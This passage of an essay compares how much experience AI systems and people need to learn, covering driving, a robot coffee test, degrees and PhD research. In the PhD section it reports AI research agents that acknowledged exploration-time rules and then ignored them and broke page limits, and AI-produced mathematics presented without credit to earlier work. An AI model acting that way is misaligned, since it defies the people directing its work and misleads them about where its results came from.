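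Patel and Branwen both note that people who are blind or deaf miss a large share of the usual sensory data, yet their general intelligence is often no different. Patel estimates that someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens before adulthood, and that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer. A contributor to the online discussion *How does the human brain compare to deep learning* reached 300 million words by a similar calculation, and noted that children who sign become fluent even though they can take in a word only while looking at the person signing. Leading language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

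The case of blind people is strong evidence that general intelligence doesn't depend on a huge quantity of sensory data, which supports Patel's argument about language models. It is weaker evidence about driving. Deaf people can learn to drive but blind people can't, and a teenager's years of judging distances and watching things move are directly relevant to the task. Someone without those years could have normal intelligence and still need much longer than twenty hours to learn to drive.

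### Practice inside a world model

Another explanation is that people learn more from each real experience by imagining how it could have gone differently. AI systems can do something similar with a world model, and two such systems have learned games from surprisingly little play.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap presented Dreamer 4 in 2025. It learned to simulate the game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, then improved by trial and error entirely inside that simulation. It was the first system to obtain diamonds, which takes a long sequence of steps, without playing the real game during training. It also did better than earlier systems that used 100 times as much data.

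When researchers gave Dreamer 4 all the video but the matching keyboard and mouse movements for only 100 hours of it, the model still learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of actions. A teenager learning to drive is in a slightly similar position. They have seen how traffic behaves from years in the passenger seat, and lessons teach them how the pedals affect the car's movement.

EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, combines a learned model with a search through possible actions. It played 26 Atari games with about two hours of practice on each. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, its median score was 1.29. It beat the human score in 15, mostly games that frequently reward quick reactions. In *Private Eye*, where rewards are rare and exploration matters, it scored 100 against a human score of about 70,000.

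These systems show that known methods can reduce the need for real practice. But the lack of a world model can't explain the hours in the table, because both driving companies already train inside learned simulators. Waymo describes simulations in which other traffic reacts to its car, so the system can learn from rare events without waiting to encounter them on the road. Building the simulators took a great deal of driving data, whereas a teenager's mental model of the road comes mostly from experience other than driving.

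Byrnes doubts that imagined practice should be left out of the count. The board-game program AlphaZero played about 40 million games against itself. He argues that this number would matter even if only 100 of those games had needed a real board, since no human player rehearses tens of millions of games mentally. He is right if the purpose is to compare AI with brains, but hours of real driving are the relevant measure for deciding whether a machine can safely learn on public roads.

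### The small computer in the car

A person drives with a whole brain, while a self-driving system has to fit on a computer in the car. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each, with nothing left for other software. If one parameter is equivalent to one synapse, which is a very rough assumption, the brain is about 3,000 times larger than a model of that size.

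Larger models learn more from each example, which Branwen calls one of the most universal findings about neural networks. A small model may therefore need many more miles of driving to reach the same standard as a large one, and beyond some point more miles may hardly help.

The car's memory limits the size of the model that drives, but not of the models that train it. Waymo trains large "teacher" models in data centres and uses them to teach smaller ones for the car. If small size alone explained why driving models need so much data, the teachers should be able to learn from fairly little, but Waymo credits its progress to very large data sets as well as computing power. Tesla is moving towards larger models in the car itself. Version 15 of its software has about ten times as many parameters as earlier versions, according to Teslarati. Tesla changed several other things at once, so if version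 15 drives better, it won't be clear how much of the improvement came from size.

### What the scaling law allows

Patel also argues that size can't close the gap, using a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted to a large set of language models in 2022:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}$$

$L$ is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. $N$ is the number of parameters in the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens in its training data. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and $A$ and $B$ are constants. The exponents are about $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$.

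The computing power that training takes is roughly proportional to $N \times D$. A compute-optimal model has the lowest loss possible for a given amount, so making it 1% larger and its data set 1% smaller should leave the loss almost unchanged. This condition gives:

$$a\frac{A}{N^a} = b\frac{B}{D^b}$$

The loss due to limited size is therefore $b/a$, or about 0.82, times the loss due to limited data. Now suppose the model becomes infinitely large. The size term disappears, and a smaller data set, $D'$, can account for the whole of the avoidable loss:

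$$\frac{B}{(D')^b} = \left(1 + \frac{b}{a}\right)\frac{B}{D^b}$$

$$\frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/b} = 1.82^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5$$

Even unlimited parameters would reduce the data the model needs to reach the same loss by a factor of only about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that people must be on "a different scaling curve altogether", because they learn from thousands to millions of times less data.

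The calculation is sound, but its result depends on the exponents. Patel says other constants wouldn't change the nature of the result, which is true in that the saving always has a limit, but that limit could be much higher. If both exponents were 0.1, the limit would be $2^{10}$, or 1,024.

The limit of 8.5 also depends on starting from a compute-optimal model. If the size term is $r$ times the data term, the greatest possible saving is $(1 + r)^{1/b}$. A model small enough to run in a car may be far smaller than the optimum for its data. If its size caused nine times as much loss as its data did, $r$ would be 9 and the limit would rise to about 3,700. The limit of 8.5 therefore doesn't rule out the argument about small computers, though nobody has published the numbers needed to calculate $r$ for a real car.

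The formula describes one way of training, on mostly fresh text, and Patel extends it far beyond the models Hoffmann's group tested. Branwen thinks much larger models would generalise better if developers trained them differently, with large adjustments at each step and small, varied data sets. This is only a proposal, and testing it would require training models with trillions of parameters.

Placing a person on the curve is even harder. A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast objected that people are much worse than language models at predicting the next token, so loss on that task is a strange measure of how efficiently people learn. Another reader pointed out that a small drop in loss might suddenly improve a model's abilities, perhaps including its ability to learn quickly.

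Driving has no agreed equivalent of this loss, and an average error can hide the rare mistakes that kill people. If driving did follow a similar curve, with $b = 0.28$, halving the loss due to limited data would take about 12 times as much data, and reducing it to an eighth would take about 1,700 times as much. A large part of the gap between the teenager and the robotaxi could then come from the difference in how well they end up driving. The scaling law is a good reason to doubt that larger versions of today's language models will learn as efficiently as people, but it does little to explain why cars need so many miles.

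### An experiment to separate the views

Researchers could take prior knowledge away from people and, separately, give more of it to machines.

For the first part, researchers would build a simulator of an invented vehicle in an invented world. The controls would be unfamiliar, the vehicle would turn and stop in unexpected ways, and nothing on the screen would resemble a road, a car or a pedestrian. Adults and learning systems would practise until they could pass the same test. This would extend Dubey's method from a small game to something closer to driving. If people lost most of their advantage, prior knowledge would explain most of the gap. If people still learned hundreds of times faster, the gap would more likely come from how they learn, although no redesign could remove everything an adult knows about objects and goals.

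The second part would turn Byrnes's challenge into a controlled trial on ordinary simulated roads. Each system would first have about 93,000 hours of varied experience that included no driving. The researchers would then measure how many hours of driving practice it needed to match human learners who had practised for thirty hours. They would repeat the trial with a car-sized model and a much larger one, with and without practice inside a world model, and compare each result with that of a system that had no earlier experience. The explanations predict different results:

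- **Prior knowledge:** the earlier experience cuts the practice needed to tens of hours, even for the car-sized model.
- **Size:** only the larger model comes close.
- **Imagined practice:** systems that practise inside a world model come close, and the others don't.
- **A missing method:** no combination of existing techniques comes close, as Byrnes expects.

The earlier experience would have to let the system act. A child pushes things over, walks round them and asks questions, so 93,000 hours of recorded video would be a poor substitute. Virtual worlds would allow the system to act, but they might leave out something about physical movement that matters in a car. One system that learned in thirty hours would prove Byrnes wrong about existing algorithms, but a failure would be less conclusive because the system's earlier experience might have been inadequate.

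## Making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted in 2007 that no robot would ever be able to enter a stranger's house and make coffee. MIRI traces the remark to an interview in *PC World* that July. On another occasion, according to Assembly Magazine, he challenged inventors to build a robot that could brew a perfect cup in his Silicon Valley house.

AI researchers took the prediction as a target. Ben Goertzel and colleagues proposed the one-sentence coffee test on MIRI's list, and Adams and colleagues, including Goertzel, wrote a longer version called the Wozniak test. The robot starts at the front door of a typical house or flat. It has to ring or knock, explain itself, go in when invited, find the kitchen, make coffee the way the householder likes it and serve it in another room. The householder has agreed to the visit but has no connection with the developers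 and no special knowledge of robotics. The robot may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

These rules describe the task and the help allowed fairly well, but they don't specify how many houses the robot must visit, how long it may take or how often it must succeed.

### What each step needs

| Step | What the robot has to do |
|---|---|
| Get into the house | Explain why it has come, and recognise a wrong address or an unwilling householder |
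| Reach the kitchen | Follow directions or a pointing hand without hitting people, furniture or pets |
| Find the machine, coffee and cup | Recognise objects it has never seen, guess which cupboard to try and remember which it has tried |
| Work out the controls | Infer what unfamiliar buttons and parts do |
| Make the coffee | Control its grip and movements well enough to scoop, pour and press |
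| Recover from mistakes | Notice a spill or a missing filter and find another way |
| Serve it | Remember how the householder takes it and carry a full cup to another room |

Working out how to use the equipment can take some physical reasoning. Adams and colleagues point out that a drip pot still works without its top, but a percolator does not. A robot might have learned this from seeing many pots in use, or it might work it out by predicting where the water will go.

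They thought the test would be extremely difficult to cheat. Developers could give a robot a database of every coffee maker, but programming its movements for every machine, cupboard and worktop would cost too much, so developers would have to build a robot that could learn other chores as well. This argument is weaker now that developers train robots on recorded demonstrations. A company could record coffee-making in a thousand kitchens and pass with a robot that can do little else. A tester could prevent that by waiting until the robot arrived to choose the chore.

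Even a fair pass of the Wozniak test would cover only a small part of human work. The Foresight Institute notes that one job on Nilsson's sample list for his employment test, "maid and housekeeping cleaner", includes everything in the Wozniak test. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus later extended the idea to a robot that can cook competently in any kitchen.

### The ten-year-old

Adams and colleagues judged that most ten-year-olds can make coffee reliably with a little experience. They estimated that after a week of watching and practising in different homes, a child could do it in the vast majority of houses. LeCun, by contrast, says that any ten-year-old can clear the dinner table and load the dishwasher without being trained to.

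Neither comparison is based on an experiment. LeCun's is also open to the objection critics make to his driving example, because a ten-year-old has sat through more than 3,000 dinners and watched adults clear up after many of them. But most of that experience is watching, which a robot can also get from video, so his version is a reasonable zero-shot test of an ordinary chore.

### Robots in homes they had never seen

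Physical Intelligence, which builds general-purpose models for controlling robots, has published some of the most relevant trials. Its π0.5 model controls a wheeled robot with two arms, simple pinching grippers and four cameras. When a person tells the robot to put the dishes in the sink, the model first predicts a smaller step in words, such as "pick up the cup", and then the movements for that step.

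*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested a robot in three real homes that were not in the robot's training data. Its tasks were to put items in a drawer, dishes in a sink and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials per task. The score was roughly the share of steps completed, so putting half the dishes in the sink earned about 50%. The researchers reported consistent success in every home.

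The model's training data included about 400 hours of mobile robots doing chores in around 100 homes. In a separate experiment, the researchers varied the number of training locations from 3 to 104 and tested the resulting models in mock homes. The model trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes. Unfamiliar homes no longer seem to make simple tidying much harder for robots.

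Making coffee for a stranger is harder than the scored trials in real homes, which lasted two to five minutes each. Black and colleagues also describe the robot cleaning a whole kitchen or bedroom for 10 to 15 minutes, but this was a demonstration, and the scores don't show how often it would succeed. The team suggests that the model would need better memory to move between rooms or remember where people store things, both of which the Wozniak test requires.

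The company's π0.7 model can do some tasks it was given no demonstrations of. *π0.7* (2026) reports success rates that often exceed 90% on tasks from training, and rates of 60–80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. The new tasks included pressing the plunger of a French press, which is one step in making coffee.

Longer unfamiliar tasks were too difficult without help. Physical Intelligence's model announcement, *π0.7* (2026), describes staff asking a robot to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer. After a few false starts, it did part of the job but didn't finish. It did much better when a person told it each step. The company then used the recorded instructions to train the part of the system that chooses the next step, and the robot performed about as well alone as it had with step-by-step instructions.

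This is a promising way to teach a robot, but it exposes a gap in the rules of the Wozniak test. The robot may ask the householder questions, so a helpful householder could end up doing all the planning. A tester would need to allow questions about where things are and how the person likes their coffee, but rule out step-by-step instructions.

It is also hard to know which tasks are new to a robot. After a long search of the training data, Physical Intelligence found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some related recordings from a public data set. These recordings looked quite different from the test, so the robot still had to combine skills in a new way, but it had trained on some relevant examples.

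A robot can already make coffee if it has trained on the task. *π\*0.6* (2025) describes a model that made double espressos on a commercial machine, and the later π0.7 does about as well. But the robot doesn't have to find an unfamiliar machine or work out how to use it, which is most of what makes the Wozniak test difficult.

Meta took a different approach with V-JEPA 2, a world model released in 2025 that follows LeCun's design. The model first learned from more than a million hours of internet video, then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan movements for robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. It successfully picked up and moved unfamiliar objects 65–80% of the time.

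Sixty-two hours is very little robot data, and the result supports LeCun's view that a system can learn a lot by watching. However, moving a cup in this experiment required far less than finding one in a stranger's cupboard would. The arms were fixed to a table, and the researchers showed the model pictures of the results they wanted. The model also took about 16 seconds to plan each action.

### Measuring more than a demonstration

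A video of a robot making coffee shows that it succeeded once, but not how many attempts failed, whether somebody prepared the kitchen or whether the robot had practised there. Physical Intelligence's scored trials are much better evidence than its videos, but the company chose the tasks and judged the results itself. Outsiders have been able to download an earlier model, π0, since February 2025, and in October 2026 the company began offering its latest models through a trial online service, which should make independent testing easier. Nobody appears to have published a trial of the full Wozniak test.

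Simulated benchmarks let different groups attempt the same tasks. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, whose tasks range from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. Developers receive 200 demonstrations of each task, recorded by people operating the simulated robot, and the robot gets 1.5 times their average completion time. The score for each task is the fraction of its goals the robot completes. The winner of the 2025 challenge, which had 50 tasks and a more generous time limit, had an average score of 26%. Because the demonstrations cover every task, the challenge mostly tests familiar chores. Another simulator, *RoboCasa365* (2026), has 2,500 different kitchens, far more than a physical trial could easily use.

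Robots still perform much worse in unfamiliar conditions. In *X2Real* (2026), researchers tested four general-purpose models on simulated tabletop tasks. Their own model succeeded 53.9% of the time in conditions similar to its training and 34.3% when those conditions changed. Partial credit can also make a robot look more useful than it is. Another model, DreamZero, scored 34 out of 100 for progress in familiar conditions but completed the task in fewer than 5% of its attempts.

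Small failures matter more as a task gets longer. Suppose a robot can do each of the seven steps in the table 80% of the time. If the steps are independent and it can't retry any of them, its chance of serving the coffee is $0.8^7$, or about 21%. If it notices every failure and can retry each step once, its success rate per step rises to 96% and its overall chance to about 75%. Recovering from mistakes is therefore very important, although a second try won't help if the robot has dropped the only cup.

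### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, which has been refining sight and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. People find the older skills effortless and so don't notice how complicated they are.

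Moravec's order of difficulty still holds. LeCun accepts that AI can excel in mathematics olympiads, yet π0.7 couldn't finish an unfamiliar five-minute chore without coaching. But tidying an unfamiliar kitchen is no longer impossible for robots, and they have become good at some delicate movements they have practised. Physical Intelligence fine-tuned models to make a peanut butter sandwich, turn a shirt the right way out and drive through a self-closing door, and π0.7 later came close to those results without separate training for each task. Robots still struggle with new tasks and with doing them reliably.

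The paradox may also arise simply because people have recorded far more about law and mathematics than about how to move their hands. An experiment by Black and colleagues fits this explanation. Removing web data from π0.5's training made it worse at handling unfamiliar kinds of object, but did not clearly change its scores on household chores. Removing data from other robots made it worse at both. If a shortage of recorded movement is the main problem, robots should keep improving as companies collect more of it.

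### Whether the body is the limit

One objection to the coffee test is that it measures the quality of a robot's hands and sensors rather than its intelligence. A robot could know exactly how to make coffee and still fail because it dropped the cup. A person who can't use their hands is no less intelligent, and some definitions of AGI leave out physical skill.

π0.5's failures had several causes. Some cabinets were physically hard for the robot to open, and its arm sometimes blocked the camera's view of a spill. Better hardware would help with both. But the robot also had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, and it sometimes opened and closed a drawer repeatedly while putting things away, which looks like a planning failure.

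Patel replies more generally, in his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, that a person can learn to operate any humanoid robot or robot arm remotely within hours. If a human operator can do useful work with the same motors and cameras, the hardware is good enough and the robot's own software is the main limit. Patel thinks AI learns so inefficiently that even millions of hours of demonstrations haven't been enough for complex, open-ended tasks.

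The training data gives him some support. The BEHAVIOR Challenge has 20,000 demonstrations, averaging about six minutes each, all with people controlling the simulated robot. So a body with two arms and simple grippers can do a wide range of chores when a person makes the decisions, at least in simulation.

Patel doesn't give data on how quickly people learn to do this. But Physical Intelligence compared the model π0.7 with ten of its most experienced operators, who had practiced on various robots for an average of 375 hours. Both had to fold a shirt using a pair of heavy industrial arms, which neither the operators nor the model had done before. The operators had no time to warm up. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time, and the model succeeded 80% of the time.

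This shows that a model can match experts on one unfamiliar combination of task and robot. It doesn't test Patel's claim, because the operators were not beginners and nobody measured how much they improved over the next few hours. The operators made only 30 attempts between them, so the true rates could differ by many percentage points.

Remote operation leaves other things untested. An operator usually works from camera images and feels little of what the gripper touches, so a task that depends on touch may be difficult for both person and machine. Operating a robot is often slower than doing the job by hand. A successful demonstration also doesn't prove that the hardware could repeat the task a thousand times without spilling hot water or breaking down. For the final stage of π0.5's training, its developers kept only successful robot recordings below a certain length, so those recordings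 can't show how often operators failed.

The body may also affect how well a robot learns. A person can operate a robot that has no sense of touch because they have spent years handling cups and already know how a full one behaves. A robot learning this through the same cameras and grippers has much less information. Patel's argument is good evidence that today's robots could do more with better software, but it doesn't rule out that their bodies also slow their learning.

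A coffee test could separate these explanations by including a human operator as a control. After the robot's attempt, a person with a few hours of practice would operate the same robot in another unfamiliar kitchen, using only its cameras and sensors. If, over enough houses, the operators usually succeeded and the robot usually failed on its own, the software would be at fault. If both usually failed, the test would measure the limits of the robot's body more than its intelligence.

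## Earning a degree and completing a PhD

In 2012, Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers behind the coffee test, proposed that a machine should earn a university degree. This is the robot college student test on MIRI's list. Goertzel would say that AGI had arrived if a robot took classes and graduated as people do. Earning a degree requires much less manual skill than making coffee, so this test avoids most of the argument about robot bodies.

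Goertzel describes intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments with limited computing resources, and a degree course fits that description fairly well. A student has a few years to pass courses in different subjects, and what they learn in one course should help in the next. MIRI contrasts general intelligence with a "Kludge AI", built by joining the best narrow programs together. Such a machine might pass many separate courses but might not be able to apply what it learned in statistics to a biology project.

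Taking classes as people do involves more than learning the material. Students choose their courses, work in groups, ask for help, meet deadlines and respond to criticism of their essays. They also remember last year's courses, so the robot would need continual learning.

The proposal doesn't specify what knowledge the robot may start with. A language model has been trained on most of the textbooks, so, as with the card game Hearts, a careful tester would have to teach it something new, such as a course on very recent material.

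### Exams and the "PhD-level" label

Answering exam questions is a weaker test because the examiner has already done some of the hardest work: choosing a question that has an answer, supplying the necessary information and deciding what counts as correct. The candidate needs only minutes or hours to finish and doesn't have to remember any of it afterwards.

AI systems have done very well on such questions. David Rein and colleagues published GPQA in 2023, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard to answer by searching the web. People who had or were studying for a PhD in the subject got about 65% right, and GPT-4 got 39%. By the end of 2025, the leading models scored above 90% on GPQA Diamond, a harder selection of 198 questions. Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-written questions on a wide range of subjects, was meant to stay difficult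 for longer. A leading model scored 8.0% in early 2025, but Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro that November.

Companies and journalists often describe models with scores like these as "PhD-level". The label is reasonable if it means that a model can answer questions that normally require a doctoral student's knowledge, but these exams provide little evidence about whether the model could complete a doctorate.

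The "PhD" label is also a poor guide to how well an AI does ordinary work. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, in the newsletter Am I Stronger Yet?, draws on a discussion among researchers and technologists about why "PhD" AIs struggled with everyday jobs. They thought the AIs lacked abilities such as managing complicated projects, noticing when an approach wasn't working and learning on the job. Benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam didn't measure any of these.

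### What a doctorate requires

An undergraduate mostly learns things that other people already know. A doctoral student has to find out something new and convince experts of it, which takes five things:

- **Choosing a question** that is open, worth answering and possible to answer.
- **Persistence** through years of work, including experiments that fail.
- **An original contribution** to the field.
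- **Judging one's own results** well enough to know when they are wrong, weak or finished.
- **Defending the work** to experts, often in an oral examination called a viva.

Many people who start a doctorate never finish. In the United States it commonly takes five or six years, and the Council of Graduate Schools reported in 2008 that about 57% of students had finished within ten. Students also get help from a supervisor, who reads their drafts and often suggests the research question, especially in laboratory sciences. A machine therefore shouldn't have to work entirely alone to match them.

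### Choosing a question

People chose the problem in most of the best-documented results so far. One example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it in November 2026 after working on it with the company's model Claude. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge directed the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his grasp of some of the mathematics.

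Alpöge seems to have supplied much of the judgement needed to choose a promising way to attack the Riemann hypothesis. Choosing the problem itself took no special judgement, since it is one of the most famous in mathematics.

An unreleased OpenAI model may have chosen mathematical problems as well as solved them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them the model's work. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians doubted that anyone at the company would have thought of some of the questions. Some were very specific, and others went against what experts believed. The mathematicians suggested that the model had come up with these questions. OpenAI didn't answer a journalist who asked about this.

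This is an interesting possibility but weak evidence, because it relies on how odd the questions look. Even if the mathematicians are right, generating thousands of questions is easier than picking one that deserves several years of work.

### Staying with a project

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) followed AI agents through entire research projects. The research questions came from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One concerned the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control those personas. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving unfamiliar kinds of data.

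For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, credits for renting processors, and access to the web. It had to write a paper good enough for a top conference, and it couldn't look up the answer in the original paper. The researchers who wrote that paper had spent months on the same question, and they marked the agent's work as conference reviewers would.

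The agents did nearly all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers had to repair only one software fault. Most of the collaborators the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, so in this respect the agents did better than predicted.

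The papers were poor, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The original authors thought the agents' first ideas were sensible and similar to their own early ones. But each agent tested its most ambitious idea on small or artificial data, gave up on it quickly and moved to a less interesting one. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then spent the remaining days arguing that no method of the kind it had been asked for could work.

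Both agents used less than half of their $3,000. They also gradually stopped following instructions. They acknowledged the rules about how long to explore but later ignored them, and both final papers were over the conference's page limit.

When the researchers repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness, the new agent had the opposite budget problem and spent all $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different ideas. That left little for testing the best one properly. It found a realistic data set, which the first agent had mostly worked without, but neither agent made an original contribution.

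Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the researchers were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself rapidly, which they acknowledge could have affected the design. The experiment had no human comparison, and a first-year doctoral student might not write a publishable paper in six days either. Still, it is hard to blame the agents' failure on a lack of time, because a student with four days left and most of the money unspent would probably try something else.

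Long projects may be difficult because they don't divide neatly into short ones. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* gives the example of a programmer who finishes one part of a large project and comes to understand the whole problem slightly better. Twenty such insights might lead the programmer to rethink the design. If a separate agent does each part and then loses its memory, those insights don't accumulate. So far, researchers have measured time horizons of hours or days on such work, while a doctorate takes years.

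In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a more modest claim than automating a PhD student. It defined this as a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work. Help Net Security reported that people had still intervened in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. This doesn't contradict the claim, since real interns also need help, but the definition leaves most of the planning to people.

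### Making an original contribution

Getting a paper accepted at a conference is an obvious way to show that it contributes something, and AI systems have done this. Kirgis and colleagues describe two examples from 2025. The Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at a major conference, where reviewers didn't know who had written them. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the company withdrew it as agreed. Another company, Intology, had a paper by its system Zochi accepted at the main ACL conference on language research, though people helped prepare the manuscript and reply to reviewers.

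These results are less impressive than they seem, because conference reviewing is inconsistent. NeurIPS has twice had two separate committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on roughly a quarter of them. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

A company that can generate papers cheaply can keep submitting them until one is accepted. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a company that submits 20 of them has a $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%, chance of getting at least one accepted. An acceptance therefore means little unless the company reports how many papers it submitted.

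Mathematics is a better place to look for original contributions because it is easier to check whether a proof is correct, though it can still be hard to tell whether the result is new. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how, in October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search but no new mathematics: it had found the solutions in existing papers that the owner of a website about Erdős's problems didn't know about.

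In May 2026, OpenAI released a model's disproof of an Erdős conjecture about how many pairs of points in a set can be the same distance apart. Later that year, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported substantial progress on ten more open problems, in subjects from geometry to cryptography.

OpenAI didn't always credit the earlier work behind its new results. One of the ten results improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in a space with 1,000 or more dimensions. Scientific American found that the proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper by the mathematician Miller and a collaborator, and that OpenAI had presented this argument as its own. Miller called the problem systematic and said it pointed to research misconduct. The improved estimate could still be new, but a doctoral examiner would expect a student to know and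 acknowledge where the main idea came from.

The number of failures also matters. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten solutions but didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. By contrast, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) gives the full record for AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that mathematicians tried on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known result in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, ran its own trial on 68 open Erdős problems with a fixed budget, so the failures are counted there too.

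According to OpenAI, the 722 manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems. If each group came from one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems. Some of the results are only partial solutions, but the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which is very little for a problem mathematicians had not solved.

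OpenAI says that nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt, but it didn't publish the prompts or how much computing each problem took. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who thinks people should treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until outsiders can repeat it with the same model. His doubt is about how the model reached the results, and a valid proof is a contribution even if the single-prompt claim is false.

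The strongest example is Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he released in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later, after running several independent checkers on 17 million lines of code. Hardly any doctoral thesis has contained a result as important, so AI has clearly helped to produce original mathematics well above the standard of a PhD.

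### Judging one's own results

AI systems are much less reliable at judging their own work. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, each agent could ask for a review from a second copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. The reviews never recommended acceptance, and they identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to start again with a better experiment. They also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewer that had reviewed early drafts more favorably.

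The agents received good criticism but couldn't tell which parts were important. The reviews listed fatal problems, such as the use of artificial data, alongside many minor ones. The experiment doesn't show whether the reviewing model could recognise a good paper, because it only saw bad ones.

OpenAI's mathematics had similar problems with checking. The company withdrew three manuscripts the day after publishing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that the company revised 14 more to fix proofs, statements and citations.

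Most of the 722 manuscripts had not yet had a thorough independent check, so 17 corrections, a rate of 2.4%, may understate the number of errors. A company representative said the company had released about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

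Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, but a person still has to check that the code matches the paper. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe moving fluids. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean proof didn't match the one in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

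A correct proof can also establish less than its author claims. In October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a consistent mathematical object. The company described this as part of a million-dollar prize problem. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026) that it was not. He points out that the official description accepts this weak form of existence only if the proof also establishes further properties, and OpenAI's didn't.

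In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit notes that the experts, in their published assessments, mostly checked whether the Lean code matched the written claims. This check is necessary, but it doesn't show whether the claims are important. The exaggeration he complains about was in a press release, so it may reflect the company's judgement more than the model's. A doctoral student is responsible for both a result and how they describe it, but when an AI system produces the result, it is often unclear who is responsible for the description.

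### Defending the work

A viva tests whether a student understands their thesis well enough to answer questions it doesn't cover. Some of OpenAI's manuscripts would be hard to examine this way. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI rubbish, although Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he read cited other people's work better.

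Human theses can be badly written too, but an examiner can ask the student to explain. Outside mathematicians can't question the model because OpenAI hasn't released it, and the company published summaries of its reasoning for only ten of the 372 groups of results. The model hasn't had a viva, so nobody has shown whether it would pass one.

The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human fully understands the Riemann proof yet. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered a large area of mathematics around it. Claude could presumably explain many of the steps, but examiners would need to understand the proof themselves to know whether Claude's explanations were right. Otherwise, they could be certain that the theorem was true and still not know whether Claude understood the proof.

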